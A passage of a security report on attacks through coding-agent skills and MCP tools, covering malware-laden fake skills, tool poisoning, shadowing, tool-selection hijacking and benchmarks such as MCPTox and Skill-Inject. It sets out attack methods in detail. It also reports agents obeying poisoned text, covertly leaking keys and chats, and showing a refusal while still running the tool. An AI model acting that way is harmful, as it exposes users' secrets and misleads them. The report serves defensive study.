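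The attacker copied add-ons for coding agents, such as ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills, and offered some as better versions under names like "ponytail-improved". iFynx's *TrojanPony* (2026), a software company's summary of the research, dates the first copies to between July 26 and August 1. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* points out that, apart from the malware, the copies worked like the originals. So a user who tested one would have had no reason to remove it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a different campaign, in which attackers cloned skills first and added the malicious code later.

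Each copy included a genuine update program from the text editor Notepad++, under a different name. Windows treats this program as trustworthy because it has a valid digital signature. When the program starts, it loads a library (a file of shared code) from its own folder. The attacker had put a malicious library there, which the signature does not cover.

The malicious library configured Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, to ignore several folders. It then installed a trojan called MopsStealer, which restarts with the computer and can download further modules, including one that steals credentials. The fake ponytail-improved started this process during installation, as a malicious package might, while the fake agents-council started it every time the agent used the skill's main function.

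AIR counted 487 public GitHub repositories that still contained the malware on November 26. The number of different malicious skills was smaller, because 413 of these were forks, which are copies of a repository under another account. GitHub keeps a fork when the original disappears, so the fakes remained after the attacker's first account was gone. Another 51 repositories offered a fake PC version of Grand Theft Auto VI, 50 of them forks made by bots, and three promoted AI desktop apps.

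The last 20 were legitimate repositories belonging to one developer. The attacker added the malware using a stolen GitHub token, a kind of password for programs. One of the repositories was a programming tutorial with about 3,300 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The attacker also added a workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically, which sent the projects' stored secrets to a Telegram chat. ThreatRoundup describes spreading through stolen repository access as one of the campaign's aims. If that succeeded, each infected programmer could expose everyone who uses their code. But all the known hijacked repositories belong to one developer, so there is little evidence yet that the campaign is spreading from victim to victim.

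Stars and security scans offered little protection. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) that five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars in total, and that the researchers suspect someone inflated the numbers. Zahn found that the catalogue Skills.sh was still listing the fake ponytail on November 29, three days after AIR's report, with passes from three security scanners.

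The number of computers the campaign infected is unknown because AIR's figures are counts of repositories. It is also unclear how many of the 413 forks belong to programmers who copied a skill in good faith and how many belong to bots used to make it look popular.

Skills were probably only a small part of the MopsStealer operation. In *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*, a December 7 report for the security company Socket, Baskin (2026) linked the same malware to a much larger set of repositories. Even if that set includes all 413 fake-skill forks, they make up less than an eighth of it.

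### A new attack or an old one?

The malware itself is not new. AMOS is a commercial product that works the same way however it reaches a Mac. Guo and colleagues found a skill called math-calculator whose remote-control code was nearly identical to that of a malicious PyPI package, apart from the address it contacted. Antiy treats ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites as a form of ClickFix, a trick that became widespread in 2024 and gets people to copy and run a harmful command themselves.

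Attackers have used similar lures in other software catalogues. Koi also investigated malicious extensions for the code editor VS Code. Their publisher impersonated well-known figures from the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The extensions had 2.7 million downloads in one marketplace and more than 200,000 in another, although many of these downloads were fake. Attackers can also plant workflows that steal secrets without using an AI extension. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports a campaign in October that used more than 500 GitHub accounts.

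The argument for calling it new is that an installed skill can do more than contribute code to a program, as a package does. It can also shape the agent's plan, have the agent run commands and lead it to install further components. Many people also connect their agents to email, calendars and messaging apps. Unit 42 argues that a malicious skill can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in, because nothing separates the skill from the agent's own authority. The attacker may then not need to steal a password.

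So far, attackers have rarely targeted the agent itself. Only twelve of the 703 skills in MalSkillBench did so, and in Liu and colleagues' study of other catalogues, Data Thieves likewise far outnumbered Agent Hijackers. Both collections may undercount these newer attacks, which leave fewer traces for a scanner or sandbox to detect. Still, a criminal who can rent AMOS and paste the same false instruction into hundreds of skills has little reason to try anything harder.

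The most important open question is whether the user or the agent carries out the fake installation step. If the user pastes the command, ClawHavoc was ClickFix delivered through a new channel. If the agent runs it without involving the user, nobody has the chance to become suspicious at that step. Antiy mainly describes deceived users. Guo and colleagues describe the agent following the same text as if it were normal guidance, and Koi, whose report is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, assumes that an agent would do so. None of them counts how often each happened.

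MalSkillBench's laboratory tests show that an agent can be led through such a sequence. The researchers generated 46 skills designed so that written instructions would get a coding agent to prepare a file, which a script would then use to deliver malware. At least one of the intended harmful actions took place in 45 of them. The researchers had a model revise and retry skills that failed, so this result does not estimate how often agents comply in ordinary use. Of the 42 skills meant to deliver malware through instructions alone, 36 passed, but the test also passed a skill if the agent recognised the attack and refused.

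Evidence from 2026 suggests that malware delivered through extensions is mostly an old attack using a new channel, so blocking known malware and unfamiliar downloads should stop much of it. This would become less true if agents did more of the installing, because a warning that makes a person hesitate may not affect an agent that treats installation as part of its job.

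## Instructions aimed at the model

The ClawHavoc attackers needed somebody to install a program. An attacker can also avoid malware by writing instructions that get the model to do the damage with tools it already has, such as tools for reading files and sending email. Putting such instructions in an MCP tool's description is called tool poisoning. In a skill, the instructions go in the SKILL.md file. These attacks are rare among the malicious skills researchers have collected, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests.

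### How tool poisoning works

The security company Invariant Labs introduced the name "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification*, published on April 1, 2025. The attack works because the model reads a tool's full description, while users usually see little of it.

Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack on Cursor, a popular coding agent, using a tool that took two numbers to add and a short text note. The researchers instructed the model to read two files whenever it used the tool and copy their contents into the note. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include access keys for other services, and the other held the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. As a pretext, the researchers wrote that the tool would fail without this step. They also told the model to fill its answer with an explanation of addition and not mention reading the files.

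When the user asked for a sum, Cursor read the files and sent their contents to the server as an ordinary parameter. It asked for approval first, but the dialog showed a simplified tool name, and the expanded view did not show the full text of the note. The tool's code just added two numbers, so a scanner that checked only the code would have found nothing.

In this case the poisoned tool had to run because its note field carried the stolen keys, but often the poisoned tool doesn't need to run. In a second experiment, text in the adding tool's description made Cursor send every email to the attacker through a separate, trusted email tool, which is an example of shadowing. A log of that session would show only the trusted tool running. Isolating the malicious server wouldn't help either, since the email tool is outside it.

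### Poisoned skill files

An attacker can put instructions to the model in a skill's short description or in the body of its SKILL.md. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the description of every installed skill enters the system prompt, the host's standing instructions to the model, before the user asks for anything. Instructions there can influence the agent even if it never loads the rest of the skill, much like a poisoned tool description. A reviewer who reads the body carefully but skims the description may therefore miss instructions in the more powerful of the two places.

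Skills are also harder to defend in principle than tool descriptions. A tool description should only describe the tool, so a sentence that orders the model to read a private key is out of place. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) note in *SKILL-INJECT* that many defences against prompt injection look for instructions in material that should contain only data. A skill is made up of instructions, so finding them there is not evidence of an attack, and the defender has to work out which ones are malicious.

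### Why attacks on tool results fail in descriptions

Prompt injection through a tool's output, like the hotel review containing a request for the user's emails, reaches the model after a tool has run. A poisoned tool description is in the context from the start and stays there whatever the user asks, so it has to influence a decision the model may not make until much later.

Attack texts written for tool results can fail almost entirely when moved into tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues tried this with texts from InjecAgent, an earlier collection of such attacks. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, those texts succeeded in 0.1% of tests with the model's step-by-step reasoning on and in none with it off. Texts the team wrote specifically for tool descriptions succeeded in 41.8% of tests with reasoning on and 14.0% with it off.

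The team attributes this to timing. A tool result is the newest item in the context and arrives just as the model is choosing its next step, so the model can mistake a bare command to forward some emails for that step. In a tool description, the same command is one line among dozens of descriptions, and nothing indicates when to act on it. A description therefore works better if it ties the action to an event, such as any file operation, and gives a reason for it, such as a security check.

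This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The two sets of texts differed in more than the trigger and the reason, the team tested only one model, and it didn't try adding triggers to the failed texts. A bare command in a description can also work. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes its simplest effective text as little more than an order to read a file and send it somewhere, with no reason given.

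*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) also found that attacks through descriptions succeeded less often than those through other channels, though by a much smaller margin. Across four models, poisoned descriptions and parameter lists succeeded in 22.6% of runs. Malicious servers, which could also return hostile content, succeeded in 34.5%, and instructions hidden in images succeeded in 38.7%.

### MCPTox, August 2025

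MCPTox, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, was the first large test of tool poisoning and used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. With help from language models, the team wrote 1,348 attacks and checked each by hand to confirm that a legitimate tool on the server could carry out the harmful action. In each test, they placed one poisoned tool alongside the real ones, made an ordinary request and recorded which tool call the model generated. An attack counted as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do the harm.

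The tests covered 20 model settings: 16 models, four of which were tested both with and without reasoning. On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was highest against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the extra text and done what the user asked.

Attacks that changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, in 46.7% of tests. Attacks that inserted an unrequested action before the user's task succeeded in 26.7%. Wang's team suggests that a changed detail is harder to notice because the model still calls the tool the request requires. Adding stock phrases that mark the text as important, or tell the model to ignore everything else, raised the average success rate by less than three percentage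 points. A filter that looks for those phrases would miss attacks that omit them, which work almost as well.

### The cross-framework study, November 2026

By late 2026, the results depended heavily on the model. Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, tested 18 models in July and presented their results in November. They ran each model through 45 attack scenarios in each of 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to connect models to tools. This gave 9,720 combinations, which they call cells.

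In each cell, the agent had access to an honest server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. The attack counted as successful if the agent made a call containing the attacker's address or the secret, or if the attacker's web address received a request. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Successful attacks | Cells counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
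| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 cells (42%), citing the poisoned description each time. That is a large change from the refusal rates in MCPTox. But recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 wrote that the text was a prompt injection but sent the data anyway.

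The secret reached the attacker's address in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. This understates how often the models complied, because in many of the scenarios the secret could not reach that address. In 1,067 cases the model put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built only to record calls.

The choice of framework made much less difference. In nine of the twelve, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, mainly because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. None of the frameworks checked the content of tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of the problem to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit answered that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain answered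 that its library is meant to pass descriptions on unchanged, and Microsoft that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted.

The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging, but the 530 cells for Opus 4.8 are 45 scenarios repeated across frameworks. The scenarios come from published techniques, so similar ones may have appeared in the models' training data. Nobody adapted the attacks to a particular model, as a determined attacker would.

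These rates also can't be compared with those from MCPTox to measure progress. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% here. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but a gap that large probably comes more from differences in the tests than in the model. R1 had the same rate in all nine of the similar frameworks, which could be because it seldom called any tools. Shaikh and Montaruli can't rule that out because they did not measure how often each model finished its task without an attack.

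### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish their own prompt-injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, a test by the security firm Gray Swan gave attackers 15 attempts at each case. The attackers succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

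OpenAI's results are more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for attacks typed directly into the chat and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, the route that extensions use.

These figures cover prompt injection in general. It is unclear whether any include poisoned tool descriptions or skill files, and the MCPTox experiment shows that results from one channel may not apply to another. The figures are broadly consistent with the cross-framework study, at least for Anthropic's models.

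### Instructions that are harmful only in some settings

The Skill-Inject benchmark, which Schmotz and colleagues released in February 2026, is a harder test than checking whether a model will obey an obviously criminal order. The researchers added instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills and gave coding agents ordinary tasks that used them, making 202 pairs of instruction and task. A separate language model then checked the records to see whether the agent had carried out the added instruction.

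Thirty of the added instructions were harmful in any setting, such as one to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. Agents still followed them at rates from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, with Opus 4.5 at 15.9%. The rate depended considerably on where the instruction appeared in the file, but little on the user's task. An attacker who can try several positions will therefore succeed more often than these single-attempt rates.

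Another 41 instructions were *contextual*, meaning they could be right or wrong depending on where the agent was working. For example, a skill for making presentations included an instruction to upload a copy of each edited file to a central backup server. This is sensible in a company that runs such a server, but if the server belongs to the skill's author, the author can use the instruction to steal every presentation the user edits.

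The researchers tested each contextual instruction under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no guidance. In the second, a policy in its standing instructions said that the company authorised the action, so the agent should carry it out. In the third, a policy prohibited that kind of action.

These conditions make it possible to test whether a model could decide from the skill's text alone. Suppose that a model follows the backup instruction with probability *p*, regardless of the company's policy. It is right with probability *p* if the company allows the backup and 1 − *p* if the company forbids it, so the average of the two is always one half. A more intelligent model can't do better, because the text is identical in both cases. The skill's author can't establish whether the company allows the backup either, since an attacker can also write that the server belongs to the user's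 company.

A model that reads the policy can score above 50%. The last column below averages the two conditions for which the researchers defined a right answer.

| Model | Followed, no policy | Followed, policy allows | Followed, policy forbids | Right choice on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 63% |
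| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 47% |

None of the 11 models in the full results scored above 65%. The models with low attack rates mostly got them by following fewer of the added instructions, including the authorised ones. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, followed more than half of the instructions that the policy prohibited.

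The strangest result came from Opus 4.5, which followed almost none of the instructions that the company had supposedly approved. In its explanations, it called the approval itself a prompt injection. This suspicion was partly reasonable, because the researchers had made the policy look like many real injections, with a heading in capital letters about a system administrator's security protocol and an order to comply at the end. They tried other headings without much success. Some of the prohibitions were also vague. In the backup example, the prohibition covered transfers to unapproved destinations but didn't say whether the server was approved.

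So the scores may understate how well these models could do with a clear policy from a source they had reason to trust. The scores don't weaken the argument about text alone. When a model lacks the information, it can stop and ask the user. The benchmark would count this as not following the instruction, but it is often the best choice, although it is of little use when an agent is working unattended.

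The text of a skill can still help identify which skills need closer review. Schmotz and colleagues asked several models whether they would recommend a skill, without giving them a task. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and only 4.4% of those with an added instruction. But it recommended none of the altered skills when a policy authorised the instruction, so it detected unusual instructions without distinguishing those that were allowed. Sonnet 4.5 recommended 10.3% of the altered skills, yet it followed 46.3% of the obviously harmful instructions while working on a task. The two tests used different sets of instructions, but the contrast suggests that a model evaluates a skill much more critically when that is its only task.

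In one further test, adding a sentence to the skill's short description, as well as to its body, raised the average rate across three models from 38.7% to 52.8%. When a policy prohibited the action, the same change raised the rate from 26.1% to 43.7%. In another test, agents carried out the harmful step more often when it was in a separate script than when it was written out in SKILL.md, in many cases because they ran the script without reading it.

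### Are more capable models easier to poison?

Wang and colleagues concluded from MCPTox that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this the "Paradox of Capability" in *When the Manual Lies*, and *Weighing the Envelope* (November 2026) repeats the idea. Shaikh and Montaruli also warn that models may become easier to poison as they get better at following instructions, although their own table gives little support for this.

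The best evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable comes from the Qwen3 models in MCPTox, where switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate at all four model sizes, by between 22 and 35 percentage points. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is much weaker. With reasoning on, the success rates from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%. Among the other models in the benchmark, Phi-4, which is fairly small, had one of the highest rates, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly below average.

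Liu, Tang and colleagues tested eight models on 32 poisoned tools, five times each, and checked the computer afterwards for traces of the attack, such as a new file. GPT-4o carried out 99.7% of the attacks. Qwen3 32B had the lowest rate, 72.3%, which the team attributes partly to its failure to follow complicated instructions. All eight rates fell between 72% and 100%, which leaves little room for a pattern, and the models between the two extremes don't rank consistently by ability.

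In that study, attacks succeeded more often when the text was in the description of a familiar tool (95.2%) than in that of a newly added one (82.8%), which would favour an attacker who takes over an existing extension. A safety filter based on Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o only to 84.4%. With the filter, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. The team says the filter made that model more vulnerable, but the difference is about three runs out of 160 and could easily be chance.

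The newer studies contradict the idea of a general rule, since some developers' models improved between generations and others' got worse. In Shaikh and Montaruli's results, the latest Claude models failed in fewer than 2% of cells, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for the two from the previous generation. Mistral's failure rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Google's models also got worse in Skill-Inject. With no policy in place, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed 37.4% of the contextual instructions and Gemini 3 Flash followed 67.6%.

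Skill-Inject also recorded how often each agent completed the user's real task, which helps to distinguish caution from inability. Haiku 4.5 followed very few of the contextual instructions, but it finished only 64.8% of its tasks, so some of its apparent safety may be inability. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all finished more than 93% of their tasks, but they differed by up to a factor of two and a half in how easily an attacker could misdirect them. They followed 26.6%, 30.2% and 67.6% of the contextual instructions, respectively.

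A model needs some competence to carry out a poisoned instruction, so very weak models can be safe by accident. That probably explains much of what the 2025 tests found. Among models that can do the work, how the developer trained them seems to matter more. Shaikh and Montaruli similarly credit each company's investment in alignment, meaning the effort to make models behave as intended. However, they inferred that investment from the results without measuring it, and differences in how the models process long contexts could also play a part.

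### Changing the agent itself

Most poisoned text is meant to make the agent take one harmful action. Some skills are designed to change the agent's purpose or to keep influencing it after the task ends. Of the twelve real skills that Guo and colleagues classed as attacks on the agent, five redirected its goals, three tried to override its other instructions, two gave it a new identity, one bypassed its safety rules, and one manipulated what it wrote.

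One of the skills that tried to override instructions posed as a mobile app builder. Its author placed a set of rules above the normal instructions. The rules limited the agent to one fixed reply, forbade it to explain what it was doing, and required it to work only by running commands. This left the user little chance of noticing a harmful command.

An attacker can make such a change last in two ways. One is to alter text that the agent reads at the start of every session, such as its standing instructions or saved memory. The model may or may not follow the altered text. The other is to alter the host's settings so that the host runs a command whenever a session begins, as the project-init skill did. The model's resistance to prompt injection is then no protection against that command, because the host runs it without involving the model. In either case, the change may be stored outside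 the skill's folder, so deleting the skill may not undo it.

*Poisoned Skills* (2026) measured how strongly text loaded at startup can affect a model. The researchers put instructions into a skill file that the agent read when it started, then made requests that the models would normally refuse. The attack's average success rate rose from 0.5% to 45%, and reached 68.9% for one model. The effect returns in every session that loads the file. The experiment shows that such text can override much of a model's safety training. It doesn't show that the same text would turn an agent against its user, because the user was the one making the forbidden requests.

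Persistent attacks, which used text meant to poison an agent's memory, succeeded in 11.5% of cells in the cross-framework study, compared with 27.2% for ordinary tool poisoning. But each test was a single exchange, so the researchers measured whether the agent accepted the text, not whether the change survived into a later session.

Malicious instructions also work less reliably than malicious code. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills for MalSkillBench, 94.5% of those that carried their attack in code passed the check that the attack worked. Only 72.0% of those that attacked the agent's role, goals or answers passed, even though refusals also counted as passes. Instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters passed 62.5% of the time, compared with 89.7% for those written openly as part of the skill's purpose. An attacker is therefore more likely to succeed with a plausible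 skill that has a harmful purpose than with a harmless one that contains hidden instructions, and the plausible skill gives a reviewer nothing odd-looking to find.

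## Extensions that interfere with other extensions

The text of every connected extension reaches the same model, so one extension can influence how the model uses another. Nothing in the context indicates that a weather tool's author has no authority over an email tool.

*Shadowing* exploits this to change how the model uses a trusted tool, as when the poisoned adding tool redirected a user's emails. *Selection manipulation* gets the model to choose the attacker's tool over competing tools. The other two attacks exploit weak checks on who published an extension. In *name squatting*, the attacker imitates a known extension so that a user, a model or a host mistakes one for the other. In a *registry takeover*, the attacker gains control of an existing listing, for example by claiming a developer's abandoned account name. The listing is genuine, so there is no misspelt name to notice.

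### Competing ChatGPT plugins

Iqbal and colleagues analysed attacks between extensions in 2023, before MCP existed. They listed what plugins, users and ChatGPT could each do, and worked out how each could harm the others. They then read the files of the 268 plugins, tried out the suspicious ones and revised their list. The resulting taxonomy is organised by attacker and victim. The table shows its main entries, and a plugin can count in more than one row.

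| Attacker and victim | Attacker's goal | Plugins with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin against user | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| Plugin against user | Collect excessive personal data | 35 |
| Plugin against user | Take over an account on another service | 27 |
| Plugin against user | Take over the user's computer | 2 |
| User against plugin | Overload the plugin's server | 1 |
| Plugin against ChatGPT | Take over the session | 6 |
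| ChatGPT against plugin | Answer requests meant for the plugin | 1 |
| Plugin against plugin | Attract all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Plugin against plugin | Take requests meant for a particular plugin | 12 |
| Plugin against plugin | Influence requests sent to another plugin | 2 |

Expedia's plugin included an instruction for ChatGPT to "ALWAYS" use it for travel recommendations. In one test, researchers installed it alongside plugins from Trip.com and Klook and asked about travel. ChatGPT used Expedia's plugin without asking which service they preferred. In another test, they installed plugins from the beauty shop Tira and from Jio, a separate company whose plugin also covered Tira's shop. When they asked to shop from Tira, ChatGPT used Jio's plugin.

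A plugin could also affect a conversation without ChatGPT calling it. AMZPRO, which helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, included an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English. With the plugin switched on but unused, ChatGPT replied in English to a question in Urdu. This effect was harmless, but shadowing works in much the same way.

Iqbal's team warns that these risks could also come from bugs, poor security practices or vague interfaces rather than deliberate attacks. Jio may not have been trying to take Tira's customers, since an honest description of a service that sells Tira's products would also match a request for Tira. The team also found two identical plugins called Upskillr from different developers. The server behind the apparent copy didn't respond, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the plugin was malicious. OpenAI told them that the issues they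 found posed no security risk to its platform.

### Shadowing and the confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own authority on the attacker's behalf. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) applies the term to AI agents. An agent may have permission to read someone's messages and send new ones. If it treats a stranger's text as an instruction, the stranger can use those permissions without having any of their own.

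Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this on Cursor:

1. The user connects Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server, which can list chats and send messages, and to an attacker's server that offers a fact of the day.
2. The attacker's tool description, which was harmless when the user approved it, now contains a false technical rule. It claims that all messages must go through a certain phone number and include the user's recent chats as proof of identity.
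3. The user asks the agent to send a message. The agent calls the trusted WhatsApp tool, but enters the attacker's number and adds the chats.
4. Cursor asks for approval. The dialog shows an unfamiliar number and a message that seems to say only "Hi", because the rest is out of view to the right and Cursor hides the scrollbar.
5. The user approves, and WhatsApp delivers the chats to the attacker.

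The deputy here is the agent, which has the user's authority to send messages. The WhatsApp server accepts the request because it is valid and comes from the user's own agent. Encryption doesn't help because it protects the message only in transit, and the agent has addressed it to the wrong person. As with the poisoned adding tool, the attack works even if the fact-of-the-day tool never runs. However, it can steal only chats that the agent has already loaded into its context.

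In a second experiment, the researchers removed the malicious server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. The agent read it while listing chats and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers had to adapt the text and found this attack somewhat harder.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested whether shadowing could redirect emails on four hosts. It worked with most of the models they tried on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the request, but at other times it displayed a refusal and ran the tool anyway. *MCPXKIT* (2025) also reports success rates above 70% for shadowing. But in Shaikh and Montaruli's later tests, the newest Claude models resisted nearly all the poisoned descriptions.

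### Getting the model to choose the attacker's tool

Shadowing works only if the user has a trusted tool worth misusing. Selection manipulation instead sends the request, and any data that comes with it, to the attacker's tool. *Les Dissonances* (2025) considers tools that do what they advertise while collecting or corrupting data that other tools handle. Because the user still gets a useful answer, they have little reason to suspect anything.

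*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, the best-known attack of this kind, which is designed for agents with large collections of tools. These agents choose a tool in two steps. First, a search program called a retriever converts the user's question and each tool's text into lists of numbers, scores how similar they are, and keeps the best matches. The model then picks one tool from this shortlist, which had five entries in the main tests.

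The attacker's tool has to succeed at both steps, so the researchers divided its description into two parts. The first part resembles the questions users are likely to ask, which gets the tool onto the shortlist. The second part persuades the model to choose it. Because the researchers assumed that an attacker couldn't see the target's model, retriever, tools or users' questions, they built a practice system and searched for the text that got the tool chosen for the largest share of sample questions there.

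The text also worked on systems it had not been tuned for. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 96.4% of requests when the collection held 199 ordinary tools, and for 85.1% when it held 9,650. A description that just ordered the model to pick the tool succeeded in 4.1% of cases in the smaller collection.

In a test on a single task, GPT-4o chose the tool 99% of the time with both parts, 63% with only the second, and just 5% with only the first, even though the first part alone always got the tool onto the shortlist.

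The defences that Shi and colleagues tested were largely ineffective. The attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time against StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data. A filter for unnatural text missed 86% of the malicious descriptions produced by the more readable version of the attack.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a current assistant. The newest models tested were from 2024, and the prompt required them to choose exactly one tool and write nothing else, so they couldn't ask the user or decline. The study also measured only which tool the model chose, not whether an attacker could steal anything afterwards.

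A reviewer may find it hard to say when a persuasive description becomes an attack, because honest developers also want the model to choose their tools, as Expedia did. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) considers an attacker who makes a tool's description indistinguishable from that of an honest tool with a similar function. A reviewer would then have to judge what the tool does, not how it is described.

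### Imitating a trusted tool

A squatted name can mislead someone browsing a catalogue. The ClawHavoc attackers used misspellings and familiar brands, but an attacker can also exploit inconsistent naming conventions. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only by an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of these groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many are probably honest alternatives, but users can't tell from the name which one is official.

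Once an imitation is installed, the model may have to choose between it and the original. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) gave five models an honest tool for fetching a dataset and an attacker's tool that copied some of its features. They made 50 requests for each combination, and half of those requests stressed the trusted destination or intended provider. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's tool. "Parameters" means that the tool accepted the data the task required.

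| What the attacker's tool had in common | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and parameters | 12% | 40% | 28% | 60% | 0% |
| Name, description and parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| Parameters and task only, with claims of official approval | 4% | 20% | 50% | 42% | 0% |

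Copying only a tool's name almost never worked, while a full copy was usually chosen over the original. Sonnet 5, however, asked the user which tool to use in 94% of full-copy cases. Asking is safer than guessing, but it helps only if the host shows the user who published each tool. When the full copy also claimed official approval, Sonnet 5 chose it in 26% of cases.

Persuasive wording can't explain the three rates of 100%, where models always chose the attacker's version, because both versions had the same name and description. The order of the tools may explain them, but Anbiaee and colleagues don't report varying it, so an attacker might do worse in another setup. The study still shows that a model can't reliably pick the right provider when the name and description don't identify it.

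The host can also run the wrong tool after the model has chosen correctly. Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. The model chose the second server's tool, but Cursor ran the first server's because it came first in the list. Greater caution by the model would not have prevented this. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue.

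### Replacing a tool before the model sees it

WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which the attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component. Some attacks replaced the website's own tool with a malicious one. Others added a malicious tool and relied on its wording to get the agent to use it.

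The table gives the share of runs in which the agent called the malicious tool and sent it data from the task.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the real tool before its first use | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Register first under the real tool's name | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Describe the malicious tool as a required step | 72% | 78% | 75% | 38% | 62% |
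| Put an instruction in a very long description | 72% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 72% |

The replacement attacks worked as well on the newer GPT and Claude models as on the older ones. A better model has little advantage here, because it receives only the malicious version and has nothing to compare it with.

Wording attacks often weakened on the newer models, though less consistently than the averages suggest. The average for the "required step" attack fell from 74% on the older models to 59% on the newer ones, but Claude's rate halved while GPT's rose slightly. For the long description, the average stayed at 36% even though GPT's rate halved, because only the newer group included Gemini.

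Replacement was also easier to notice, because agents completed the user's task in only 17% to 18% of those runs, compared with 81% to 85% for the two wording attacks in the table. However, Lee and colleagues point out that a malicious tool could return a convincing result and let the task continue. In a separate test, replacing the tool worked every time if the attacker finished before the agent started, but never at the three later points the researchers tried.

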